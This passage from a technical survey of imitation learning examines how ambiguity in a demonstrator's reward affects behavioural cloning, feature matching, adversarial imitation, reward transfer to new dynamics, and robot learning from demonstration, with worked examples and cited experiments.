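Whether a learner needs to resolve the ambiguity depends on what it will use the reward for. Under a general test from Skalse and colleagues, the ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward that fits the behaviour leads to the same result there. This can be true when the learner only has to fetch the cup as the teacher did, with the same arm at the same table, and it can then do so without picking a reward at all. If somebody has moved the kettle, the rewards that fit the teacher's behaviour usually don't all lead to the same result.

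### Copying the teacher's actions

Behavioural cloning avoids the ambiguity because it never infers a reward. Its main difficulty is that a small error takes the learner to a state for which it has no examples, where it is more likely to err again. ALVINN had this problem after drifting. For this reason, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that a low error on the demonstrations doesn't guarantee success when the robot runs on its own.

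Suppose a learner receives a reward of 1 for each step it stays on the teacher's path, but has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step. After its first mistake it never recovers, and it receives nothing more. It loses 0.53 on average over 10 steps and 1.97 over 20, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. Over 100 steps, it loses 37 of the 100 available. In general, a mistake at step $h$ of $H$ can lose all the remaining rewards, and with a mistake rate of $\varepsilon$ the average loss is roughly $\varepsilon H^2/2$ while $\varepsilon H$ is small. If the learner could always recover within a step, it would lose only about $\varepsilon H$, which is 1 of the 100 available in the 100-step task.

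The standard remedy is DAgger, short for data aggregation. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it, the learner runs its current policy, asks the teacher for the right action in each state it reached, adds the answers to its data and trains again. After a few rounds, the data include the learner's own mistakes and how to correct them. The method requires a teacher who stays available to answer.

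For years the usual conclusion was that cloning needs a number of demonstrations that grows with the square of the task's length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is often too pessimistic. Their idea is to count whole runs that contain a mistake instead of counting mistaken steps. A simple case shows why this helps. Let the teacher be deterministic, and let the learner choose among $N$ deterministic policies, one of which is the teacher's. A policy that would depart from the teacher somewhere in a fraction $p$ of runs agrees with all of $n$ independent recordings with probability $(1-p)^n\le e^{-pn}$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that agrees with all the recordings has

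$$p\;\le\;\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{n}.$$

The learner does exactly as well as the teacher until it first departs from the teacher's behavior, and a departure reduces its total reward by at most $R$, the largest total reward possible in a run. The expected loss is therefore at most $R\log(N/\delta)/n$. With a million candidate policies and 1,000 recordings, we can be 95% confident that the learner departs from the teacher in at most 1.7% of runs, regardless of how many steps a run has.

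Foster and colleagues prove a bound of this form for learners that maximise the probability of the teacher's recorded actions, which is how people usually train neural networks for cloning. If the reward per step is at most 1, then $R=H$ and the loss grows in proportion to the length of the task, not its square. As calculated earlier, an error rate of 1% on every step still ruins a long task, but a learner that has reproduced a thousand long recordings without error is very unlikely to have an error rate that high.

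The result holds only if the learner uses the same rule, or at least shared parameters, throughout the task. If it learns a separate rule for every step, $\log N$ grows with $H$ and the quadratic dependence on $H$ returns. It also returns in the worst case for teachers who act randomly, but disappears if no single action matters much. When the conditions hold, asking the teacher questions helps less than people had thought. Foster and colleagues construct a world with two states and two actions in which no learner can avoid a loss proportional to $H/n$, even if it can query the teacher throughout. They also trained learners to control a simulated walking robot and to play an Atari game, and found that lengthening the task did not increase the loss as a share of the total reward.

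Another condition is that the learner must be able to represent the teacher's policy, and often it can't. For example, the teacher may act on seeing the kettle when the learner's narrower camera misses it. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), which studies imitation under partial observation, found that cloning got markedly worse as tasks got longer, and DAgger less so. It concludes that this kind of mismatch may be a more basic cause of the growing error than a shortage of demonstrations. So the claim in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) that cloning is poorly suited to long tasks is about right for a learner that can't represent its teacher's policy, but too sweeping for one that can.

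The ambiguity can do much more harm when movement is continuous. A robot never copies a force or an angle exactly, so the harm depends on how fast small deviations grow rather than how many there are. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a learner can meet a standard bound on its training error and still deviate from the teacher by an amount that grows as $2^H$ over $H$ steps. At that rate, a deviation of one millimetre exceeds a metre after ten steps. Predicting the teacher's actions from earlier states provably slows the growth, which helps explain why robots often do better when they commit to several actions at a time.

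None of these problems comes from the teacher's hidden reward. Foster and colleagues' bound holds under *every* reward whose total stays between 0 and $R$, because it relies only on comparing the learner's path with the teacher's. If the two paths are the same, they earn the same total reward, whatever the teacher's objective.

### Matching the teacher's averages

A learner that copies each action does more than it needs to if it knows roughly what kinds of things the teacher might care about. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features of the state, $R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. In driving, one feature might indicate a collision and another the middle lane. The learner knows $\phi$ but not $w$. For any policy, define the expected discounted total of each feature:

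$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\Big].$$

Since the reward is linear in the features, the value of the policy is just $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. Now suppose the learner finds a policy $\tilde\pi$ whose feature totals lie within $\varepsilon$ of the teacher's, $\mu_E$. Then for every allowed $w$,

$$\big|w\cdot\mu(\tilde\pi)-w\cdot\mu_E\big|\;\le\;\|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E\|_2\;\le\;1\cdot\varepsilon.$$

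The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second uses the fact that a vector's Euclidean length never exceeds the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The learner does nearly as well as the teacher under the teacher's reward without knowing which reward that is. It also does nearly as well as the teacher under all the other rewards, including $-w$, under which the teacher may have performed terribly.

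To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng start from an arbitrary one and repeat two steps. They look for the weights under which the teacher beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, and then they compute the best policy for those weights and add it to the collection. When the widest margin falls below $\varepsilon$, some mixture of the collected policies has feature totals within $\varepsilon$ of the teacher's. To follow the mixture, the learner draws one policy at random before it starts and sticks to it. The loop ends after a number of rounds of order

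$$\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}.$$

The learner must also estimate $\mu_E$ from recordings, and $\frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$ of them suffice for success with probability $1-\delta$. This conservative bound comes to about 19,000 recordings for 15 features, $\gamma=0.9$, 95% confidence and a loss of at most a tenth of the largest possible total.

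In practice the method needed far fewer recordings. Abbeel and Ng tested it in a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried rewards. With a handful of recordings, the learner performed nearly as well as the teacher. A learner that copied the teacher's action wherever it had seen one, and otherwise moved at random, needed many more. In a driving simulator, one of them demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, including a "nasty" style that hit as many cars as possible. The learner reproduced all five recognisably. In the nasty style, the teacher was in collision 11.7% of the time and the learner 13.3%.

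The weights behind these policies show that success depends little on finding the right reward. In one style, the driver kept to the middle lane, ignored other cars, and hit any in the way. The reward used to generate the learner's policy gave the middle lane a weight of 0.81 and collisions a weight of +0.009, which implies that the driver slightly liked crashing. This did no harm on the simulated highway, because the learner crashed about as often as the driver had. But a planner using the same weights on a wide, empty road with one parked car would earn slightly more reward by hitting the car.

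The guarantee depends on which features are listed. Suppose a driver always keeps to the middle lane and the only feature is the car's position from left to right. A learner that drives on the far left half the time and on the far right the other half matches the driver's average position exactly. Abbeel and Ng avoided this problem by giving each lane its own feature. If the closest weighted sum of features differs from the true reward by up to $e$ in each state, two policies with the same feature averages can differ in value by up to $2e/(1-\gamma)$, and the learner cannot detect the difference. If a teacher steers round a kettle but the features leave out the kettle, matching those features does not guarantee that the learner will avoid burns.

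### Letting a discriminator find the differences

Choosing the features by hand is the weak point, and the loop above suggests how to avoid it. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* interprets the weights that Abbeel and Ng compute in each round as a classifier that distinguishes the teacher from the learner's attempts so far. The learner then looks for a policy that the classifier mistakes for the teacher's. On this reading, the "reward" describes how the learner still differs from the teacher, and a more flexible classifier could detect differences that nobody had thought to list.

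Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon built such a method in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). They train two neural networks against each other. The discriminator $D(s,a)$ receives state-action pairs from both sides and estimates the probability that a pair came from the learner. The learner's policy earns more reward for pairs that the discriminator attributes to the teacher, and improves by ordinary reinforcement learning. Together they solve

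$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log(1-D(s,a))]-\lambda H(\pi),$$

where $\pi_E$ is the teacher's policy and $H$ rewards the learner for randomness. Write $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ for the expected discounted number of times that a policy visits a pair. The best discriminator against a fixed learner is $D=\rho_\pi/(\rho_\pi+\rho_{\pi_E})$, so it can find fault until the two sets of visits agree. The value of a policy under a reward on states and actions is $\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)R(s,a)$. If the visits agree, the learner therefore earns what the teacher earns under every such reward, as it did with Abbeel and Ng, but now without a list of features.

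At that point the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere. The learner's training reward, $-\log D$, is then the same for every state and action. A perfectly successful run thus ends with a constant reward, the degenerate solution that fits any teacher, and the imitation is none the worse for it. (Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning changes the form of the discriminator so that a usable reward is left at the end.)

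Ho and Ermon's main experiment used nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. They trained a teacher on the true objective of each task, gave the learners varying numbers of demonstrations, and compared their adversarial method with cloning and with two methods that match features. On the harder tasks, their learner almost always reached at least 70% of the teacher's performance, however few demonstrations it had. On the humanoid it equalled the teacher with every number they tried, while cloning never got above 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, in which an arm reaches for a target. The adversarial learner saves the teacher's time, but it has to practise at length in the environment, which cloning doesn't.

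### Doing better than the teacher in the same place

All these learners are meant to equal the teacher. A learner meant to surpass it must be able to compare policies the teacher never used, and that does require a reward. The ambiguity is still harmless if the teacher is entropy-regularised or Boltzmann-rational, the learner assumes the correct one of these two models with the correct amount of noise, and the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. Under these conditions, by Corollary 48 in Skalse's paper, any reward the learner recovers from unlimited data ranks all policies exactly as the teacher's reward does, because shaping and redistribution don't change that ranking.

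The two-state example shows this. Its teacher switched out of state 1 and stayed in state 2 nine times in ten, and two different rewards explained this behavior, one built from $v=(0,0)$ and one from $v=(0,10)$. Counting only reward, and not whatever the teacher gains from randomness, the teacher collects a discounted total of −3.25 from state 1 under either reward. A learner that *always* takes the teacher's usual action collects −1.05, an improvement of 2.20. From state 2, all the totals are 10 higher under the second reward than under the first, but the improvement is still 2.20 under both. The learner can therefore tell that it should avoid the teacher's occasional lapses, and how much this helps, without knowing whether the teacher likes or dislikes moving to state 2.

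A perfectly optimal teacher's behaviour may not determine how inferior policies rank. This matters when the learner can't carry out the best policy and has to choose among the others.

### New dynamics and new discount factors

The guarantee fails once the surroundings change, and Skalse shows that it can fail completely. To quantify the failure, he measures how far apart two rewards are under a given set of dynamics and discount factor. He first removes from each reward whatever shaping and redistribution could have added, by finding the shortest vector that differs from the reward only in those ways. He then divides that vector by its length to remove the scale. Finally, he takes half the ordinary distance between the two results. Comparing the original rewards entry by entry would not work, because a very small reward and its negative are numerically close but rank all policies in opposite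 orders. For rewards that don't value all policies equally, a distance of 0 means that they rank all policies alike, and a distance of 1 means that one ranking is the exact reverse of the other. Up to a constant factor, the distance also measures how much an agent could lose, as a share of the possible range, by optimising one reward when the other is the true one.

Four theorems describe what happens when someone uses an inferred reward outside the setting where the teacher acted. They cover optimal, entropy-regularised and Boltzmann-rational teachers.

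- Theorem 52: if the new dynamics differ from the old ones at all, some rewards that explain the same behaviour under the old dynamics have different optimal policies under the new.
- Theorem 53: whatever the teacher did, the distance between rewards that fit its behaviour, measured under the new dynamics, reaches 1 or comes arbitrarily close to it.
- Theorem 54: the conclusion of Theorem 52 also holds if the discount factor changes and the dynamics don't, provided that in some state the choice of action affects what comes next.
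- Theorem 55: under the same proviso, so does the conclusion of Theorem 53.

If two rewards lie at distance 1 and the teacher has one of them, a learner that settles on the other ranks policies in the reverse of the correct order. A change of any size can cause this, even a change to one transition probability in one state or a change in the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.89.

Skalse illustrates the case of new dynamics with a robot on a slippery grid. When the robot tries to move right, it ends up to the right, upper right or lower right with equal probability, and it slips the same way in the other directions. The robot could have either of two rewards (the numbers are one choice among many). Reward A gives 1 for any move that ends further right, −1 for any that ends further left and 0 for a move straight up or down. Reward B gives −1 for a move straight right and 2 for a diagonal move to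 the right, with the signs reversed on the left, and 0 for a move straight up or down. Under both rewards, trying to go right averages 1 (for B, $(-1+2+2)/3=1$), trying to go left averages −1, and trying to go up or down averages 0. Any teacher on this floor therefore behaves the same under A and B. On a dry floor, where every move goes as intended, the robot should go right under A but left under B.

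The ambiguity can do harm when the discount factor changes. Suppose an agent can go from a start to a goal either directly or through a stop in between. Adding $0.9X$ to the reward for going to the stop and subtracting $X$ from the reward for going on to the goal makes no difference to an agent that discounts by 0.9, because it values the later loss at $0.9X$. An agent that discounts by 0.8 values that loss at only $0.8X$, so the detour gains $0.1X$. With $X=100$, that is a bonus of 10 for a detour the teacher may have had no interest in. If the new factor is 0.89, an $X$ of 1,000 gives the same bonus. Nothing in the teacher's behaviour limits $X$, so the bonus can be large even when the two factors are close.

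### Disabling the switch

The two-state example shows what this does to a prediction. Suppose the "switch" action stops working, so that both actions leave the agent where it is. What would the teacher do in state 1 now? Since both actions lead to the same place, the value of the next state no longer affects the choice, and an entropy-regularised teacher compares the immediate rewards alone. With $v=(0,0)$ these are −0.105 for switching and −2.303 for staying. The difference is still 2.197, so the teacher should go on choosing "switch" with probability 0.9. With $v=(0,10)$ they are −9.105 and −2.303, and the probability is

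$$\frac{e^{-9.105}}{e^{-9.105}+e^{-2.303}}\approx 0.001.$$

A teacher of this second kind put up with "switch" only for the sake of state 2, and has no reason to choose it once it leads nowhere. Other members of the same feasible set give other answers:

| Reward the learner picks | "Switch" in state 1 while it works | "Switch" in state 1 once disabled |
|---|---|---|
| $v=(0,0)$ | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| $v=(0,10)$ | 0.9 | 0.001 |
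| Depends only on the state | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Staying always earns 0 | 0.9 | more than 0.999 |

Depending on $v$, the predicted probability of choosing the disabled switch can be anything strictly between 0 and 1. If $v=(0,x)$, the log-odds of that choice are $2.197-0.9x$, and $x$ can be any number. Even unlimited recordings of the teacher with a working switch don't narrow this range.

The reward for $v=(0,0)$ equals the logarithm of the teacher's action probabilities, so its exponentials sum to 1 in every state and the soft value is zero everywhere, whatever the dynamics. An agent that optimises this reward will therefore follow the teacher's old policy in any environment, and a learner that infers the reward and plans with it does more work to get the same policy as behavioural cloning.

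The 9 that the $v=(0,10)$ reward deducts in state 1 could be written as a penalty either for choosing "switch" or for arriving in state 2. While the switch works, choosing it always leads to state 2, so the two readings are equivalent. Once it is disabled, a penalty for arriving no longer applies, and the prediction goes back to 0.9. Shaping alone is therefore harmless when the dynamics change, provided it is written in terms of the state the agent actually reaches. The harm comes from not knowing whether a penalty belongs to the action or to its result, which is the redistribution that Theorems 52 and 53 rely on.

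The last row of the table matters because it reflects common practice. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study the transfer of rewards to new dynamics or discount factors. They point out that the problem isn't well defined until someone adds a normalisation, which picks one reward from each feasible set. Their normalisation fixes the average one-step reward in every state under some chosen policy. Setting the reward of one action to zero, which is standard in economics, is a special case. Given a normalisation, they can reduce the effect of estimation errors by solving the equations for the old and new environments together, and they confirmed the benefit in a simulator of sepsis treatment. But the normalisation, which is only a convention in the environment where the teacher acted, becomes a claim about the teacher's preferences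 in the new one. In the two-state world, "staying earns 0" amounts to claiming that the teacher likes the switch action in state 1 enough to keep choosing it even if it had no effect.

A learner with no basis for such a claim might do better not to act. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies this idea to imitation under arbitrary changes in dynamics by giving the imitator a rule for stopping partway through a run.

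### When the change is small

Disabling the switch is a drastic change. One would hope that a slightly worn switch makes only a slight difference, and Theorem 53 seems to forbid even that. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that under suitable assumptions the hope is justified. They consider a teacher with dynamics $P^0$ and a learner that has recovered a reward under which the teacher is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal. If the learner then optimises this reward under new dynamics $P$, its loss under the teacher's true reward is at most

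$$\varepsilon_P=\frac{2}{\eta}\max\Big\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\;D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}(P^0,P)\Big\}.$$

Here $D$ is the largest distance between any two rewards that the learner considers possible. The angle $\theta_{\max}$ measures the difference in direction between the reward changes that are invisible under the old dynamics and those that are invisible under the new. It goes to zero as the dynamics become alike. The constants $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the problem and on how the teacher trades reward against randomness.

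The theorem requires several assumptions. The teacher must be regularised, with a preference for randomness strong enough that every action has nonzero probability. The function that encodes this preference must be strongly convex and reasonably smooth. Shannon entropy, used in the examples above, qualifies. Every policy must visit every state with at least some minimum frequency, which holds, for instance, if the agent can start in any state. The sets of states and actions must be finite, and the reward must depend only on state and action. The candidate rewards must also form a bounded set, or $D$ would be infinite.

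The bound comes from splitting the difference between the recovered and true rewards into two parts. The first part was visible where the teacher acted, and it has length at most $\sqrt{2\hat\varepsilon/\sigma}$ because the teacher is nearly optimal under the recovered reward. The second part is shaping that was invisible there, and it has length at most $D$. Under the new dynamics, only a component of this shaping becomes visible, with length at most $D\sin\theta_{\max}$. The loss is at most $1/(2\eta)$ times the square of the sum of the bounds on the two visible lengths, $\sqrt{2\hat\varepsilon/\sigma}$ and $D\sin\theta_{\max}$.

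The two-state world shows how this fits with Theorem 53. Suppose the switch fails with probability $q$, leaving the agent where it is. Replacing the reward for $v=(0,0)$ with the one for $v=(0,x)$ then has the same effect on behaviour as lowering the reward for switching out of state 1 by $0.9qx$ and raising the reward for switching out of state 2 by the same amount. This distortion is proportional to the product of the change in the dynamics, $q$, and the hidden shaping, $x$. If $x=10$ and $q=0.01$, the distortion is 0.09, and under both rewards the teacher is predicted to choose "switch" in state 1 with probability about 0.9. If $x=10{,}000$, the distortion is 90, and the predicted probability under the second reward drops to about 0.001. Theorem 53 applies to a fixed change in the dynamics with unbounded rewards, while Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the rewards and let the change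 shrink.

The two results also differ in what they measure. Skalse's distance ignores scale. If the parts of two rewards that still matter under the new dynamics are tiny and point in opposite directions, the distance between them is 1, but an agent that optimizes the wrong one loses almost nothing in absolute terms. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound this absolute loss, so their bound can hold even when the learner ranks policies backwards, as long as the policies differ little in reward.

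They agree with Skalse that a reward learned from one teacher, with no restriction on its form, isn't guaranteed to transfer perfectly to all dynamics in any neighbourhood of the original, however small. Their approximate guarantee can also be weak. With Shannon entropy, their lower bound on $\sigma$ shrinks exponentially as $1/(1-\gamma)$ grows, so even a small error in fitting the demonstrations may make the bound useless for a far-sighted teacher. The learner also needs a value for $D$. The recordings of the two-state teacher fit $x=10$ and $x=10{,}000$ equally well, so the learner has to assume any limit on how strongly the teacher might feel about an action.

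## How does a criterion mixing task success with imitation arise?

A robot needs some cost to minimise before it can move, so its builder can't leave the choice among candidate objectives open. Schaal, Ijspeert and Billard (2003), in *Computational Approaches to Motor Learning by Imitation*, describe the usual way out with a teacher who reaches for a cup along a strangely curved path. If the learner's cost is the squared distance between hand and cup, the learner will get the cup and ignore the curve. A learner that should copy the curve as well needs another term, which penalises deviations from the teacher's path. In symbols, the cost becomes

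$$J=a\,J_{\text{task}}+b\,J_{\text{copy}}.$$

Schaal and colleagues call this mix of task success and imitation a "hybrid criterion". They write that whether to include the imitation term depends on whether the learner should imitate only the task or also the way of moving. The learner can't determine this from the recording. Near the end of the paper, they count extracting the intent of a demonstrated movement among the most crucial problems that nobody had yet formalised.

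They also sort imitation methods by whether the learner is given the goal of the task. In direct policy learning, or behavioural cloning, the learner isn't given the goal, and the cost contains only the copying term. It can't improve by practising, because its only measure of success is how closely it matches the demonstration. Other methods give the learner the goal and use the demonstration as a first attempt, which the learner improves by trial and error. Model-based methods also give it the goal, but they use the demonstration only to learn a model of how objects respond to the learner's actions, and then plan with that model.

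Some earlier experiments show that a learner may need to copy very little once it has the goal. In Schaal's *Learning From Demonstration* (1996), a simulated learner had to swing a pendulum from hanging to upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly, so it had to pump the pendulum back and forth. After five successful demonstrations, the learner could pump immediately, but it took as long to learn to balance as a learner that had started from scratch. When it instead used the demonstrations to build a model of the pendulum, and practised on the model between real trials, it needed only two or three trials. On a real robot arm that balanced a pole, a 30-second demonstration cut the learning time from 10–20 trials to one. The learner used these demonstrations to learn physics, but its objective came from the reward Schaal specified and did not depend on what the teacher preferred.

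### The pendulum and the arm

In *Robot learning from demonstration*, Atkeson and Schaal (1997) tried the swing-up task on a real robot arm, starting with direct copying. A person swung a pendulum upright by moving the hand that held it, and the robot repeated the hand's motion. The pendulum did not get even halfway up. Swinging depends on timing, and Schaal had already found that this kind of arm doesn't execute its commands exactly, so even a close copy of the hand's path did not reproduce the pendulum's motion.

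The robot then planned its own movement. At each moment it paid the cost

$$(x-x_d)^{\mathsf T}Q\,(x-x_d)+u^{\mathsf T}Ru,$$

where $x$ is the current state of the hand and pendulum, $x_d$ is their state at the same moment of the demonstration, and $u$ is the robot's command. The matrices $Q$ and $R$ say how much each kind of deviation and each command costs, and the researchers adjusted them by hand. The robot succeeded on the fifth trial, after a change to the drag coefficient in the planner's model of the pendulum. (Schaal and colleagues' later review gives the figure as three to four trials.)

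This cost has no separate term for success. But the teacher got the pendulum upright, so a robot that keeps the pendulum's angle close to the demonstrated angle will too. A large weight on that angle therefore works as a task term, and one on the hand's position works as a copying term. The designers distinguished task from manner when they chose the weights in $Q$.

Atkeson and Schaal write that the robot learned a reward function from the demonstration. The robot learned only the reference $x_d$ in that function, and the designers chose the quadratic form and the weights. It also learned a model of the pendulum from its own attempts. One can centre a cost of this form on any recording, just as the cost $(u+kx)^2$ in linear control fits any gain. The method worked as engineering, and it worked quickly. The abstract recommends adding a component that corrects task performance without using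 the model, because planning can't correct errors in the model's structure.

### Copying first and practising afterwards

A robot can also use the two criteria in turn, first imitation and then task success. In *A Kendama learning robot based on bi-directional theory* (1996), Miyamoto, Schaal and colleagues taught a robot arm kendama, a Japanese game in which the player tosses a ball on a string and catches it in a cup. They reduced a person's movement to a few via-points, positions the hand has to pass through. The robot followed a smooth path through these points, then shifted them until it succeeded.

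Miyamoto and Kawato (1998), in *A tennis serve and upswing learning robot based on bi-directional theory*, did the same for a serve. The robot had to toss a ball from a holder on the racket's grip, hit it, and land it in a goal about two metres away. Copying alone failed again, and the racket missed the ball on the first trial. They split the task in two. For the toss, the robot adjusted the two via-points on either side of the ball's release. It moved each coordinate by a centimetre to see where the ball went, then used the results to compute corrections. By trial 25 it hit the ball with the centre of the racket, but the ball still missed the goal. The robot then adjusted the racket's angle at a via-point close to the moment of impact. Learning finished by trial 60, and the next five serves, with the same planned movement, also landed within the goal's width of about 25 cm.

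In Miyamoto and Kawato's first version, corrections to the stroke spoiled the toss. They had to choose via-points that allowed each to be corrected without disturbing the other, at first by intuition and later by calculating which points affected which result. So the designers supplied the goal, its division into parts and the numbers the robot could change, while nearly everything else about the movement came from the demonstration.

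A later robot shows more clearly why the demonstration was needed. Kober and Peters (2010), in *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, guided an arm with seven joints through one successful catch of a ball on a 40 cm string. The robot reproduced the movement accurately and missed the cup by about 13 cm. It then practised with a reward of

$$r=\exp\!\big(-100\,[(x_c-x_b)^2+(y_c-y_b)^2]\big),$$

which depends on the horizontal distance between cup and ball at the moment when the ball falls past the cup's rim. At every other moment the reward is zero. The robot first caught the ball after about 42 trials, did so regularly after 75, and hardly ever failed by the end of 100. (A nine-year-old's first catch came after 35.)

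A robot that waved its arm at random would seldom get the ball up to the rim, so it would seldom earn any reward to learn from. Copying the teacher got the ball high enough for the robot to start learning from the reward. Kober and Peters's algorithm searches close to the movements it has already tried, and they warn that it's likely to fail if the demonstration is too far from a good solution. Because the search stays close, the final movement still resembles the teacher's, although the reward depends only on where the ball ends up. The robot would also keep a harmless habit of the teacher's, because nothing in the reward discourages it.

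The task reward also had to require the ball to be falling. Otherwise, the robot could have learned to hit the bottom of the cup with the ball.

### Ten centimetres of curve

A small calculation shows what the weights in a mixed criterion do. Suppose the teacher's path to the cup bows 10 cm away from the straight line, and the learner must choose its own bow $h$. A straighter reach takes less effort, so let the task cost be $h^2$ and the copying cost $(h-10)^2$. The learner minimises

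$$a h^2+b(h-10)^2.$$

Setting the derivative $2ah+2b(h-10)$ to zero gives

$$h=\frac{10\,b}{a+b}.$$

With equal weights, the learner's path bows 5 cm from the straight line. If the teacher was avoiding a kettle that the learner can't see, and the kettle extends 8 cm from that line, the learner's hand hits it. If the curve was a habit, the 5 cm deviation is wasted effort. If the teacher wanted the curve for its own sake, the learner reproduces half of it.

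The weights express a guess about the teacher's reasons, and in the following case that guess is a probability. Suppose the learner believes that the right bow is 10 cm with probability $q$ and zero with probability $1-q$, and that its loss is the squared distance between its own bow $h$ and the right one. The expected loss is $q(h-10)^2+(1-q)h^2$, which is smallest at $h=10q$. The mixed criterion gives the same bow if $q=b/(a+b)$. A designer who picks equal weights is therefore building a learner that considers it equally likely that the teacher did or did not intend the curve.

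Squared loss is wrong for a kettle, though it may be reasonable when the curve is a matter of taste. Suppose a collision carries a penalty $C$ and the kettle is there with probability $p$. Every bow below 8 cm runs the same risk, so its expected loss is $h^2+pC$, while the loss for a bow of 8 cm or more is just $h^2$. The best choice is therefore either to go straight or to bow exactly 8 cm, never something in between such as 5 cm. Bowing is better when $pC$ is greater than 64. The designer can still produce either choice, with $b=0$ or $b=4a$, but choosing between them requires estimates of $p$ and $C$, which a single recording of the teacher's hand doesn't provide.

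### Weights from repeated demonstrations

Setting the weights by hand was unsatisfying, so Aude Billard, Sylvain Calinon and others looked for a way to get them from the data. They called the cost a metric of imitation, which *Robot Programming by Demonstration* (Billard, Calinon and colleagues, 2008) describes as a way of "expressing quantitatively the user's intentions". The usual approach was to have the teacher repeat the task several times under slightly different conditions and give the most weight to whatever stayed the same.

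Billard, Epars and colleagues (2004), in *Discovering optimal imitation strategies*, had a person push coloured boxes on a table. The person made five pushes, always with the same box, in the same direction or with the same hand, to make the pattern stand out. For each of these three features, the learner computed the share of pushes that used the most frequent option. It then divided each share by the sum of the shares to get the weights. Suppose the teacher makes five pushes to the right, three with one hand and two with the other, and pushes two of the boxes twice and a third box once. The shares are 1 for direction, 0.6 for hand and 0.4 for box. They sum to 2, so the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

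In this example the teacher spread the pushes as evenly as possible over both boxes and hands. Yet the hand gets more weight than the box, only because a person has two hands and the table held three boxes. The method still told the demonstrated strategies apart in simulation, and the team confirmed this with video of a person and a real humanoid robot. They note that adding up separate costs may be invalid when the features are correlated.

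A learner that weights features by their consistency across demonstrations can't tell which ones matter if the teacher repeats everything faithfully. *Goal-Directed Imitation in a Humanoid Robot* (Calinon, Guenter and Billard, 2005) reports this problem with a small humanoid that faced a person across a table with two coloured dots on it. The person reached for a dot, either with the nearer hand or across the body, and repeated each movement five times. The set-up comes from an experiment in which children usually went for the right dot, but often with the wrong hand. The learner gave a feature a weight of 1 if it varied no more than sensor noise, and 0 if it varied as much as in random arm movements. The weights for joint angles, hand path, distance from hand to dot and choice of hand all came out between 0.73 and 1.

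The robot's arm was too short to reach the far dot across its body, so it couldn't satisfy all of these at once. To resolve the conflict, the researchers weighted each group of features by a priority they chose. They compared equal priorities with a set that gave 4/7 to the distance between hand and dot, 2/7 to the hand path, 1/7 to the joint angles and nothing to the choice of hand. The table gives the costs of two possible responses to a reach across the body; the robot chose the one with the lower cost.

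| Priorities | Dots on the table | Cost of reaching across the body | Cost of using the nearer hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | yes | **0.16** | 0.36 |
| Equal | no | **0.14** | 0.47 |
| Dot first | yes | 0.22 | **0.08** |
| Dot first | no | **0.11** | 0.16 |

With equal priorities, the robot imitated the gesture and missed the dot. When the dot had higher priority, the robot touched it using the other arm, and imitated the gesture again when there were no dots. The recordings were the same in both cases. Calinon and colleagues conclude that statistics alone can't determine the priorities, and that a learner would need feedback or explicit teaching.

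A year later the same three went back to statistics, with weights that change during the movement. In *On Learning the Statistical Representation of a Task*, Calinon, Guenter and Billard (2006) minimise

$$H=(\theta-\theta_d)^{\mathsf T}W_\theta(\theta-\theta_d)+(x-x_d)^{\mathsf T}W_x(x-x_d),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the joint angles, $x$ for the position of the hand, and the subscript $d$ marks a generalised version of the demonstrated movement. The formula looks like the pendulum cost, but here each $W$ is the inverse of the covariance of the demonstrations at that moment. Where the teacher varied a lot, deviations are cheap, and where the teacher was precise they are expensive. A person guided the robot's arm five times through moving a chess queen. The ways of approaching the piece varied and the ways of grasping and pushing it didn't, so the robot was free at first and strict later.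 It then placed the queen correctly on squares that the teacher had not used, and in another task it brought a piece of sugar to its own mouth with the head turned to new angles.

The researchers correctly point out that they had not represented any of these goals explicitly in the control system. But they had decided in advance to record the hand's path with the target as the origin, so precision near the target shows up as low variance. If they had measured from the robot's shoulder, the same movements towards a target in different places would have varied widely at the end.

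In the cup example, inverse-variance weighting sets $b$ in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the teacher's bow over several reaches. A bow that varies by 0.5 cm therefore gets a hundred times the weight of one that varies by 5 cm. This helps identify a sloppy curve that the teacher didn't intend. However, it can't distinguish between a teacher with a firm habit, one avoiding a kettle that never moves, and one who cares about the handle, because all three will be consistent.

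### When nobody can write the task down completely

Around 2018, computer animation gave the copying term another purpose. Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, trained simulated characters to perform kicks, flips and walks from motion-capture clips while also pursuing goals such as hitting a target with a ball. The reward at each step was a weighted sum of an imitation reward, for matching the poses in the clip, and a task reward:

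$$r_t=\omega^I r^I_t+\omega^G r^G_t.$$

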